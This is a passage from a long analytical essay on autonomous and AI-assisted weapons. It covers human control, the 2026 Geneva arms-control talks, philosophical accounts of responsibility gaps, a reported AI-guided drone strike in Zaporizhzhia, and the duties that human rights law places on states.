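Tracing requires someone who understands the weapon well enough to answer for it, and a commander can do that without following the network's arithmetic. For example, the commander might know from long trials that the weapon confuses tanks with tractors in fog, and keep it grounded in fog. In practice, this understanding tends to be split among several people. The engineers know the error rates, the commander knows the village where the weapon will be used, and the officer who clicks "approve" may know neither.

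Neither condition requires a human to approve each strike. A ship's automatic gun that fires at incoming missiles can satisfy both without anyone approving each shot. Approval is also not enough for control in this sense, because a list of suspects can fail both conditions even if an officer signs off on every name.

One difficulty is deciding whose reasons the system should respond to. A commander who wants a bridge destroyed, a lawyer who wants civilians spared and a company that wants to sell its drone may all want it to behave differently. An inspector would also struggle to say whether the system responds to reasons well enough, and soldiers and treaty negotiators need a standard that is easier to check.

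### Limits on targets, area and time

One such thing is a limit on where, for how long and against what a weapon may operate. Suppose a drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. On a road with 20 civilian vehicles an hour, a one-hour patrol leads to an expected

20 × 0.001 = 0.02

wrong attacks. If the same drone patrols five such roads for a day, it meets 2,400 civilian vehicles, and the expected number is 2.4. The machine is no better or worse in the second case, and nobody has looked inside it. The commander has reduced the danger by a factor of 120 simply by giving it less time and space.

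This calculation uses an error rate, which an army may not know for the conditions of the current war. A cap on the number of attacks limits wrong strikes even when the error rate is unknown. A drone that can strike only three times before it must return can't make more than three wrong strikes, whatever it has learned to respond to. This makes a cap particularly useful for opaque systems, but it doesn't limit how many people each strike may kill, and a commander can get around it by launching 500 drones.

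The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants treaty law to require limits of this kind. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires. It also calls for a ban on any autonomous weapon that a person's presence or proximity can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. It would restrict the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Unlike a tank, a bus is military only while it is used that way. It can be a lawful target when it carries soldiers in the morning, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time a weapon finds it.

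The ban on targeting people has the widest consequences. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police would adopt them, and that criminals and armed groups would copy them. A critic might reply that the rule would still let machines kill tank crews, though not people on foot. The ICRC would have to answer that a tank is much easier to identify than a fighter and that its crew gives up less by being inside it. This argument is good on the risk of error but weaker on whether machines should kill at all.

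None of these bans would stop an army from using a program like Lavender, which nominates people for an officer to approve. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, or when and where. Lavender's operators knew all three, but they did not know whether the man they were targeting was a fighter.

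### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They disagree about whether new law is needed. Russia and the United States say existing law is enough, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chairs the talks, told Reuters that other states want new rules because existing law places duties on states and individuals, not machines.

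Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to an automatic transcript of a meeting to prepare for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It claimed that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with the law, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States wanted experts to keep working out how existing rules apply. Austria replied that further discussion without a clear aim would settle nothing, and that letting each state interpret the matter for itself could undermine the law.

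Existing law forbids indiscriminate weapons, but it doesn't specify how reliable a weapon must be or how long it may search for targets on its own. States that agree on the law could therefore still deploy very different weapons. A treaty could narrow these differences, but only among the states that join it, and those most likely to use these weapons are among the least willing to join.

A group of government experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained a provisional definition of an autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its makers intended. He also distinguished a group of targets that an attacker has chosen, such as one particular formation, from a category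 such as "tanks", from which the machine chooses. This distinction is a useful test of control, because a person who specifies only a category has described what to attack without deciding it.

Days before the vote, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep the draft's paragraph on human control. That paragraph required a responsible chain of command and the ability to switch a weapon off. It also listed limits on targets, time, area and the number of attacks, and allowed only a human to change the weapon's mission.

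Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text from the UN talks still treats human control and judgement as necessary for compliance with international law. But references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed after Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts. France later said the text still lacked, among other things, limits on a system's power to change its own mission, and Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to exercise control.

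The *Washington Post*, as relayed by IANS, also reported that the American and Russian delegations removed a requirement for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The newspaper relied on documents and three unnamed people. Human Rights Watch's list of cuts omits this one, so it is less certain than the others. If the account is right, states dropped the provision that most directly addressed decision-support software. But the requirement would have achieved little without a standard for the review, because an officer could meet it by spending 20 seconds on each name.

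Removing the word "explainable" may matter less than it seems. In a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued that a system needs to be predictable and explainable only as far as this informs human judgement and keeps its effects lawful. The chair said that the final text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. An opaque weapon could meet that requirement after thorough trials, which is roughly Wood's position. Dropping "predictable" and "reliable" is harder to defend, because that position depends on the weapon having those qualities.

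States also interpret the remaining words differently. The final phrase is "control and human judgment", although Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" before both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. Under that reading, a state could set a drone's limits in the morning, lose contact with it and still claim to control it.

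The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the report. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support at the start of the week but then lost its substance. By Friday delegates were discussing a "framework protocol" that few of them could explain. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still included negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected both to negotiating and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three states had agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions. Løvold works for an organisation that wants a treaty, but Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, drawing on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, also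 reports that a majority favoured binding rules, that the United States and Russia opposed them, and that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate".

The experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding instrument is "still open", according to Anews. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block negotiations. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the convention. States did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia have joined neither ban.

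### National policies

Until a treaty exists, each army largely decides how much human control to require. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders can exercise that judgment when they decide where and how to use a weapon, and the directive does not require a person to approve each strike. President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to IANS.

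Britain's policy, published in 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to define autonomous weapons and to ensure human control throughout their life. The debate over loosening the policy is partly about how much freedom it already gives, because a government could allow far more autonomy without rewriting it, by deciding that the context calls for less human involvement.

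Jamming gives armies a strong reason to want drones that can strike without live approval. If the enemy cuts the link between a drone and its operator, a rule that requires live approval makes the drone useless. Limits set in advance may be an adequate substitute for the operator when a drone is hunting tanks on an empty stretch of front for half an hour. They would be a poor substitute when it is looking for fighters in a town, because no boundary on a map separates the fighters from everyone else, and the operator can no longer see the scene to check again.

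## Who is responsible when an opaque system kills the wrong people?

When a soldier kills a civilian, investigators can ask what he saw, what he believed and what his orders were. But if a drone kills a civilian after losing contact with its operator, the last human decision may have been to launch it an hour earlier. Some philosophers conclude that such a death can leave a responsibility gap, in which someone should answer for the harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible.

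### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what happened and knew, or could have found out, that it might happen. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient a drug mislabelled at the factory lacks knowledge. Devitt (2022), writing about teams of humans and AI, similarly requires that a person understood her situation, could have intervened and was free to decide for herself. Ignorance does not excuse a person who brought it on herself, so a commander who never opens a drone's test reports cannot plead that she did not know about its faults.

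Opacity barely reduces a commander's control over the launch, because she can always choose not to launch a drone she doesn't understand. It weakens control more for an officer who is supposed to correct the system, since he can't easily tell when to overrule it. But opacity mainly limits what people know. A commander may know from tests that a drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, without knowing which vehicle or why. That is often enough for moral blame, just as a man who fires a rifle into the air over a city can be blamed without knowing whom the bullet will hit.

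Opacity can also hide a fault that someone did commit. Suppose the network that learned to recognise tanks by their mud leads a drone to attack a muddy bus. The engineers who never tested it on dry ground are to blame, but investigators may never discover that the network was relying on mud. Strictly, this is a failure of proof and not a responsibility gap, in which nobody is at fault. Better records and more testing might solve the problem of proof, but they can't identify a culprit if there isn't one.

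### Sparrow's argument

Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of the responsibility gap in 2004. People had traditionally held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it did, because that person could predict and control it. Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that learn, since neither maker nor operator can predict their behaviour, even in principle. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

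Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). His argument has six steps:

1. An army fights justly only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. If an autonomous weapon kills people it should have spared, the candidates are its programmer, the commander who sent it and the machine itself.
3. It is unfair to hold the programmer responsible.
4. It is unfair to hold the commander responsible.
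5. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
6. So an army that uses such weapons does not fight justly.

Sparrow defends the first step by appealing to respect. He thinks the least an army owes the people it kills is to treat their lives as important enough for someone to answer for their deaths.

Sparrow argues that the programmer is not responsible. If she warned the army that the weapon might choose the wrong targets, those who used it anyway accepted that risk. And the more a machine learns for itself, the less its choices are hers, just as parents are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. Armies do hold officers responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, but if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the commander's order does not determine whom it kills. Sparrow argues that the machine can't be responsible either, because it can't suffer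 and so can't be punished. He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control fully but don't understand enough to bear the blame.

His main example was a future aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. No weapon in service has such reasons. For existing weapons, steps three and four have to rest on Matthias's point that nobody can predict what the machine will do. They therefore weaken as testing makes a weapon more predictable, even if it remains opaque.

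### Is there really a gap?

Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that the commander does have control, because she decides whether the weapon flies. Officers are responsible for what their human subordinates do, even though they can't read those subordinates' minds. On this view, a commander who knows that a drone sometimes attacks civilians and still sends it over a market has knowingly put people at risk, and she can't reasonably object when others blame her.

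This makes her responsible for taking a risk, which may be different from being responsible for a death. Suppose two commanders send identical drones over similar roads, and only one drone kills a bus driver. Either both commanders did wrong or neither did, depending on whether the risk was reasonable, and the difference between them is luck. Himmelreich's reply therefore satisfies Sparrow's first step only if it is enough for someone to answer for the decision that led to the death, without being guilty of the killing itself.

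Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compare autonomous weapons to bridges. Engineers can't build a bridge that will never fall, so a public authority sets a tolerance, such as the wind a bridge must withstand. The builder is to blame if the bridge falls in a light breeze, but perhaps nobody is if it falls in a storm far worse than the standard covers, provided the standard was fair. Similarly, a government could set a weapon's permitted error rate, the manufacturer could be responsible for meeting it, and the commander for using the weapon only as intended. Simpson and Müller think the main moral question is then whether this arrangement distributes the risks of war fairly, for instance between soldiers and the civilians around them.

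A tolerance also helps investigators find fault when they can't explain any single death. Suppose the standard allows one wrong attack per 1,000 civilian vehicles, and drones of one type pass 5,000 civilian vehicles in a month. If the drones just met the standard, they would make about five wrong attacks. If their errors were also independent, the chance of eight or more would be about 13 per cent, so eight would be weak evidence of a fault. The chance of 15 or more would be less than 1 in 4,000, so 15 would give investigators good reason to suspect the manufacturer or the way the army used the drones.

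In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard objects to the idea that a machine could make moral decisions without being responsible for them. Either the machine is a genuine agent and can bear responsibility, or it only carries out decisions that people have built into it, much as an official form does. The second option describes the three-weight truck score well, since somebody chose its features and threshold. It is less convincing for the network that learned to respond to mud, because nobody decided that mud should count. Robillard could say that the designers chose a method that finds its own patterns, but that is a decision to take a risk, which brings him back to Himmelreich's position.

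Maximilian Kiener argues that the problem with AI is an abundance of responsibility. For a targeting system, the candidates would include the people who labelled the data, set the threshold, approved the weapon in legal review, bought it and launched it. Responsibility is hard to divide among them when each can blame the others. Armies had this difficulty before AI. After the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon blamed a series of failures and said it would punish nobody.

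### An error nobody could have foreseen

Suppose an army has tested a tank-hunting drone thoroughly and uses it only in conditions like those of the tests. The drone attacks an ambulance. Months later, engineers discover that a new reflective film on the ambulance's roof, seen in low sun, produced a pattern that the drone's network classed as armour. Nobody could reasonably have been expected to test for this.

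The commander knew that the drone might fail in some unknown way, but any machine might. If knowing this were enough for blame, drivers would be to blame for every accident caused by a hidden crack in a brake pipe. Robillard can trace the attack to the designers' decisions, but none of those decisions was faulty. Kiener lists many contributors, but none of them is to blame if they all did their jobs properly.

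Simpson and Müller's reply still holds because it accepts that, under a fair standard, some people will die through nobody's fault, as they already do when a shell has a hidden defect. Accepting the reply means giving up Sparrow's first step, at least if that step requires someone to be guilty of every wrongful death.

The reply has limits. A tolerance is only as reliable as the tests behind it, so an army that moves the drone to a country with different vehicles can't assume that its errors still fall within the standard. The excuse also ends once the army knows about the film, because a second attack on such an ambulance is then foreseeable. A commander who keeps flying the drone unchanged is knowingly taking the risk. But if 500 drones share the same software, they may destroy several ambulances before anyone learns of the first attack.

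People can also owe something for a death that was not their fault. Bernard Williams's example is a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. He will feel a regret that no bystander feels, and others would think less of him if he did not. An army in this position can admit the killing, compensate the family and tell them what went wrong. Opacity makes it hard to give that explanation, because the army may not know what went wrong.

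### What the law requires

Moral blame is not enough for a criminal conviction. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge unless the statute provides otherwise. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeal judges held in 2014 that this awareness amounts to virtual certainty. A commander who expects her drone to hit only tanks is not virtually certain that it will hit anything else, however careless she has been.

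The dispute is over recklessness, which Devitt defines as foreseeing a harm and doing nothing to prevent it, whereas a negligent person never considers the harm. At an early stage of the Lubanga case, judges at the International Criminal Court accepted that a person who foresees a risk and reconciles herself to it can have the necessary intent. Two years later, other judges of that court rejected this in the Bemba case. The Yugoslavia tribunal, which applied different rules, had held in the Galić case that recklessness is enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

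Unless recklessness is enough for guilt, a commander who sends an untested drone into a crowded town, hoping for the best, may have committed no crime that the court can try. If it is enough, the drone's opacity counts against her, because she knew she could not tell what it would attack.

When one name in ten on a target list is wrong, a commander who orders 100 strikes can be virtually certain of attacking a civilian, but the risk in any particular strike is only 10 per cent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz understands the law as requiring intent tied to a specific attack. He thinks a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if her weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. A prosecutor could try to treat the whole campaign as one attack, but the defence would probably object strongly.

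Article 28 of the statute, on command responsibility, sets a lower standard of knowledge. A military commander is guilty if forces under her effective control commit crimes that she knew or should have known about, and she fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This works well against a commander who ignores reports that her operators are sending drones at civilians. But if no person committed a crime in the drone's attack, there is no crime she can be guilty of failing to prevent.

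A state can be responsible even when no individual is at fault. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations. The family of a dead ambulance driver would not have to show which officer or engineer was at fault, only that the state broke a rule, for example by failing to take feasible precautions. But if the army did everything feasible, there may be no violation and so no duty to pay. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed making states liable for serious harm from autonomous weapons even if they broke no rule. The family would then receive compensation without anyone being wrongly blamed.

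### The strike at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Operators had directed the drone towards a particular station, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the software is believed to choose the final target on arrival, such as a propane tank that it has learned to recognise. The drone apparently never reached a tank. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that it dived towards the station and exploded against the wall of a neighbouring building. None of these accounts suggests that the software mistook the victims for something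 else.

The findings about the software come from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators. They say the drones carried cameras but no antennas, and that none of the six or so in the group was transmitting. Rzeczpospolita points out that missing antennas would not prove much, since a drone can fly a preset route without choosing a target. The better evidence is an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer, from which the experts say they recovered images of the terrain and code showing what the drone had learned to attack. Reporters photographed such modules in two other drones, but Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed. Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting, according to Outlook India (2026). The claim that software chose the target has therefore been reported but not independently proven.

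If the reports are right, the operators chose where to send the drone but had no control over it after launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But they also chose the place, and people who send explosives to a city petrol station can foresee that there may be victims. Irtafax's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви*, a Ukrainian report from the time of the attack, states that staff and drivers were at the stations when the drone strikes began that morning.

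A petrol station is normally a civilian object, though one that supplies an army can be a military objective. The operators may have believed that this one supplied an army, but no published evidence shows what they believed. If they knew it was civilian, attacking it was a war crime, and a prosecutor would not have to prove that they meant to kill anyone.

The commander's identity and orders are unknown. Whoever ordered the flights could have kept an experimental weapon away from the city, and may have had reason to, because Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones there since May. The American research institute CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russia has probably fielded another fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and has kept developing it "despite resulting civilian casualties". If the commander had seen reports of those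 casualties, the danger was foreseeable. The choice of target also seems to have been more than one operator's idea, because drones hit several stations that day, and UNN's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026) reports that another strike on a station in the city killed one person the same week. UNN does not say whether that drone used AI.

The developers controlled what the network learned to recognise. If the code does show propane tanks at petrol stations as targets, somebody trained the network to attack them, so a strike on one would be the weapon working as designed. The collision with the wall, however, may have been a fault that tests would have revealed or an accident no one could have predicted, and the published accounts do not show which.

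Developers may also stand outside the chain of command. According to CSIS, civilian engineers and volunteers began work on the Molniya, the type of drone reportedly used at Zaporizhzhia, before the state paid for mass production. In a case with no reported connection to the strike, The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports the AI company's claim that a Russian group used its coding tool to try to build an autonomous swarm of attack drones. A commander can't discipline such people as soldiers, although international criminal law applies to civilians too.

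Nvidia confirmed that it made the photographed module. It says the module is a civilian product, sold to students and start-ups among others, and that it does not sell it in Russia. Resellers do, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Nvidia controlled the first sale but not what the buyer did with the module. It could have known, however, that its products were reaching Russian weapons, because a year earlier an automatically generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), had recorded Ukrainian intelligence reports of the same kind of module in the V2U. That is a reason to expect Nvidia to check its distributors more carefully, but it is far from enough to make the company guilty of a particular strike. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants liability for companies that build these weapons,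 and a maker of general-purpose chips is not obviously one of them.

Russia's responsibility is the easiest to establish. Its armed forces launched the drone, so the state is responsible if the attack was unlawful, whether a person or a program picked the tank. Making Russia pay compensation is harder. In 2023 the Council of Europe set up a register where victims of the war can record their losses, but Russia does not recognise it. Ukraine has opened a criminal case, according to Irtafax. The International Criminal Court can also try crimes committed on Ukrainian territory, even though Russia is not a member, and in 2024 it issued arrest warrants for senior Russian officers over strikes on Ukraine's electricity grid.

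So Zaporizhzhia is a weaker example of a responsibility gap than it first appears. According to reports, people chose a petrol station in a city and sent explosives to it, and the machine selected only which part of the station to hit. Responsibility would be much harder to assign if operators had sent a drone to an isolated ammunition depot and it had attacked a bus instead, for reasons nobody could reconstruct.

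### When the operator takes the blame

The opposite danger is that people blame whoever was nearest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and its makers.

A road accident shows how this can happen. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software had classed her in turn as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle, and Uber disabled the car's automatic emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but Uber had given her the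 dull job of watching a machine that was usually right, and investigators criticised the company's safety culture.

Devitt fears the same for military operators. Armies tend to explain unlawful killings by pointing to "bad apples", who kill civilians on purpose, or "mad apples", who have broken down under the strain. She adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whom the army has put in situations where they can't decide well. An officer who has 20 seconds for each name on a list, and who naturally tends to accept the machine's answer, meets neither of the usual conditions for blame very well, because he can't find out whether the target is a fighter and he may lose his post if he refuses.

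Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who distinguishes accidental civilian deaths from "systemic" ones, which result from an army's rules of engagement, procedures and training. Armies often class systemic deaths as accidents or blame them on individuals. Crawford wants to hold the military organisation itself morally responsible. Some philosophers object that an organisation can't feel guilt or shame. But it can change a procedure, which the officer with 20 seconds can't do. The commanders who wrote the procedure can also be blamed as individuals.

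The officer is still partly to blame if he knows that one name in ten is wrong and approves every name without protesting or asking for more time. But the commander who set the pace knew the same error rate and could have slowed the work down, so he should bear more of the blame than the officer. Punishing only the officer would also leave his replacement working at the same pace.

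## What does human rights law demand before and after a killing?

Punishing an officer does little for a victim's family if the state never tells them why their relative died. Human rights law places duties on the state itself, both before and after it kills someone. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018) gives the fullest account of what this means. The committee consists of independent experts who monitor how states apply the Covenant. Courts take its comments seriously, but the comments do not bind states.

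### Policing and war

A killing can be arbitrary even if national law permits it. The committee looks for injustice, unpredictability and a lack of due process, and expects force to be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Police may kill intentionally only to protect life from an imminent threat. They may not shoot an escaping convict who poses no such threat, whatever he did.

The rules for fighting a war are much looser:

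| | Policing | Fighting a war |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be killed | A person who poses an imminent threat to life | Combatants, fighters in an armed group, and civilians while they take a direct part |
| When | Only while the threat lasts | At almost any time, unless they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight |
| Arrest instead | Required if it would remove the threat | Usually not required, though some lawyers disagree |
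| Harm to bystanders | Officers must plan to minimise it | Attackers must take precautions, and the expected harm must not be excessive |

The UN Human Rights Committee treats human rights law and humanitarian law as complementary in war, so an attack that breaches distinction, proportionality or precautions also violates the right to life. An army that approves a list of names without carrying out feasible checks may therefore breach both.

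Soldiers who control a demonstration in occupied territory are usually policing, so the stricter rules apply to them. An army could lawfully use a program to find targets in a battle but break the law by using it the same way a few streets away, where its soldiers are policing. This gives governments a reason to call a situation a war. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, warned in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council that armed drones had spread easily beyond recognised battlefields.

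### States that deny the Covenant applies abroad

Under Article 2 of the Covenant, a state owes these rights to everyone "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States reads this to mean that a person must meet both conditions, and concludes that the Covenant does not protect people abroad. Israel denies that the Covenant applies in the West Bank and Gaza, though the International Court of Justice rejected that position in 2004.

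The committee reads the Covenant as protecting anyone over whose right to life a state exercises power or effective control. This includes people outside the state's territory whose right to life is affected by its military activities in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. On this view, a man about to be killed by a drone crew has rights against the crew's government. Critics can object that the word "jurisdiction" then excludes almost nobody, since killing a person always affects his right to life. But on the American view, a government could avoid its obligations under the Covenant by killing a suspect across a border.

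The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a different treaty, has moved between these positions. In 2001 it held that people killed when NATO bombed a television station in Belgrade were outside the attacking states' jurisdiction. In 2021 it took a similar view of the active fighting between Russia and Georgia. But in 2025 it accepted that Russia had jurisdiction over people its attacks had harmed across Ukraine.

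The committee's view is of little practical use to families in Gaza, Iraq or Iran, because neither Israel nor the United States allows individuals to bring complaints to the committee. Both states must still obey international humanitarian law, but its duty to prosecute mainly covers war crimes, and many mistaken killings are not war crimes.

### Why a forecast is not a threat

Imagine that police have a program that predicts who will commit a shooting. It gives one man a 90 per cent chance of doing so within a year, and tests have shown that such scores are accurate. If the risk is spread evenly over the year's 8,760 hours, the chance that he will do it in the next hour is

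1 − 0.1^(1/8,760) ≈ 0.00026

or about 1 in 3,800. The police have time to watch him, question him or ask a judge for a warrant. Even if they were certain that he would shoot someone within the year, they would still have those options today, so killing him would not be necessary. He might also change his mind. Greater accuracy does not solve this problem, and neither does a readable model.

Opacity also makes it harder to meet the committee's requirement that the law define the grounds for killing precisely enough to prevent arbitrary use. A rule that let officers shoot anyone with a score above 0.8 would fail this test if nobody could say what the score measured.

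A machine could be more useful for recognising a present threat, such as a man raising a gun. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch doubts that autonomous weapons could do this lawfully. The weapons may misread a face or a tone of voice, a frightened person may behave differently in front of a machine, and a machine cannot talk that person into putting down a knife as an officer might. In one test the report describes, a model would have used force against someone moving backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards, and more data only increased its confidence.

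Human Rights Watch thinks machines are unlikely ever to read people as well as people do. That forecast could prove wrong, but better perception would not remove another limit on police robots. An officer may shoot a man who is about to stab her because she is protecting her own life. A robot has no life to protect, so its use of lethal force could be necessary only to save someone else. Heyns noted that future robots might be able to immobilise or disarm people, which would make killing necessary even less often.

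### McCann and the duty to plan for error

The leading case on acting on mistaken intelligence is *McCann and Others v. The United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1995. In March 1988, British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), Daniel McCann, Mairead Farrell and Sean Savage. The soldiers believed that the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button. The suspects were unarmed and the car contained no explosives, although they had been planning a bombing and police later found their explosives in Spain.

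The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot, and it did not find that they had violated the right to life. But by ten votes to nine it held that Britain had violated it, because of how the authorities controlled and organised the operation. They let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border, did not allow enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, and passed a series of working hypotheses to soldiers trained to shoot to kill.

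One of those hypotheses came from Soldier G, a bomb-disposal adviser who reported a "suspect car bomb" after a brief look at the car. The soldiers on the street understood that someone had definitely identified a bomb. Targeting software can remove uncertainty in the same way when it shows an officer the word "target" instead of a score. Under *McCann*, the officer's honest belief may clear her without clearing the state that withheld the uncertainty from her.

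The government had argued that intelligence is always incomplete. The nine dissenting judges agreed, and accused the majority of judging with hindsight. They thought a mere suspicion of a bomb in a crowded town would have justified the same response. They also pointed out that a police siren had happened to sound, perhaps prompting the movements that alarmed the soldiers, and that the suspects might otherwise have survived.

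Some of the majority's criticisms do rely on hindsight, but not the one about the car message, since Soldier G knew at the time that he only suspected a bomb. The dissenters' point about urgency is stronger, but it would not apply to an army that had time to check. The rules for hostilities are looser than those for police operations like the one in *McCann*, but the duty to take precautions also applies to those who plan an attack.

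### Autonomous and nuclear weapons

In General comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee says that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. It says that states should not develop or use them, in peace or war, unless it has been established that their use conforms with Article 6 and other international law. This puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, but it is not a ban.

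A state could try to meet that burden for an opaque weapon with test results. No test could show that a machine feels compassion, but Human Rights Watch accepts that the right to life does not require compassion. It argues only that compassion helps people to use force with restraint. It also objects that machines cannot respect the dignity of the people they kill, and no error rate, however low, would answer that objection.

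The committee goes further on nuclear weapons, considering both their use and the threat to use them incompatible with respect for the right to life. In 1996 the International Court of Justice had left open whether either could be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence. Nuclear-armed states do not accept the committee's view. But the comment also requires these states to guard against accidental use. Under the comment, a state can violate Article 6 by creating a foreseeable threat to life even if nobody dies. A state could therefore breach the Covenant by using an unreliable warning program, even before the program caused a launch.

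Heyns called for national moratoriums on autonomous weapons, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots noted when it endorsed his report. In 2022 the Human Rights Council asked its advisory committee to study how new military technology affects human rights, and to report in 2025. Human rights have had less attention in the Geneva weapons talks, which take place under a treaty about armed conflict. A treaty limited to war would leave police forces free to buy the same weapons. Human Rights Watch (2024) listed human rights law among the concerns the Geneva talks had overlooked. It welcomed a General Assembly resolution, adopted by 166 votes to 3, that opened a wider discussion in New York.

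### What the state owes after a death

A state must investigate whenever it knows, or should know, that it may have killed someone unlawfully. The committee expects the investigation to be independent, prompt, thorough and transparent. It also expects investigators to examine the responsibility of senior officials and identify lessons for preventing similar killings. Investigators must establish why the state targeted particular people, its legal basis for doing so, and the procedures its forces followed before, during and after the killing.

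The state should also tell the victim's family about the investigation, let them present evidence, and publish the findings with only those redactions that are absolutely necessary. Even after a lawful killing, a state may violate the relatives' own rights if it tells them nothing about how the person died. In war, a state should generally disclose how it identifies targets and whether it considered less harmful alternatives. That disclosure seems to include the role of any targeting software.

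If investigators find a violation, the state owes full reparation, which may include compensation. A family that sues the manufacturer instead may fail. Human Rights Watch explains that American law protects a defence contractor from claims over a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Opacity could help the contractor, because a contractor does not have to warn about dangers it never discovered.

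### "No way of knowing": a strike in Iraq

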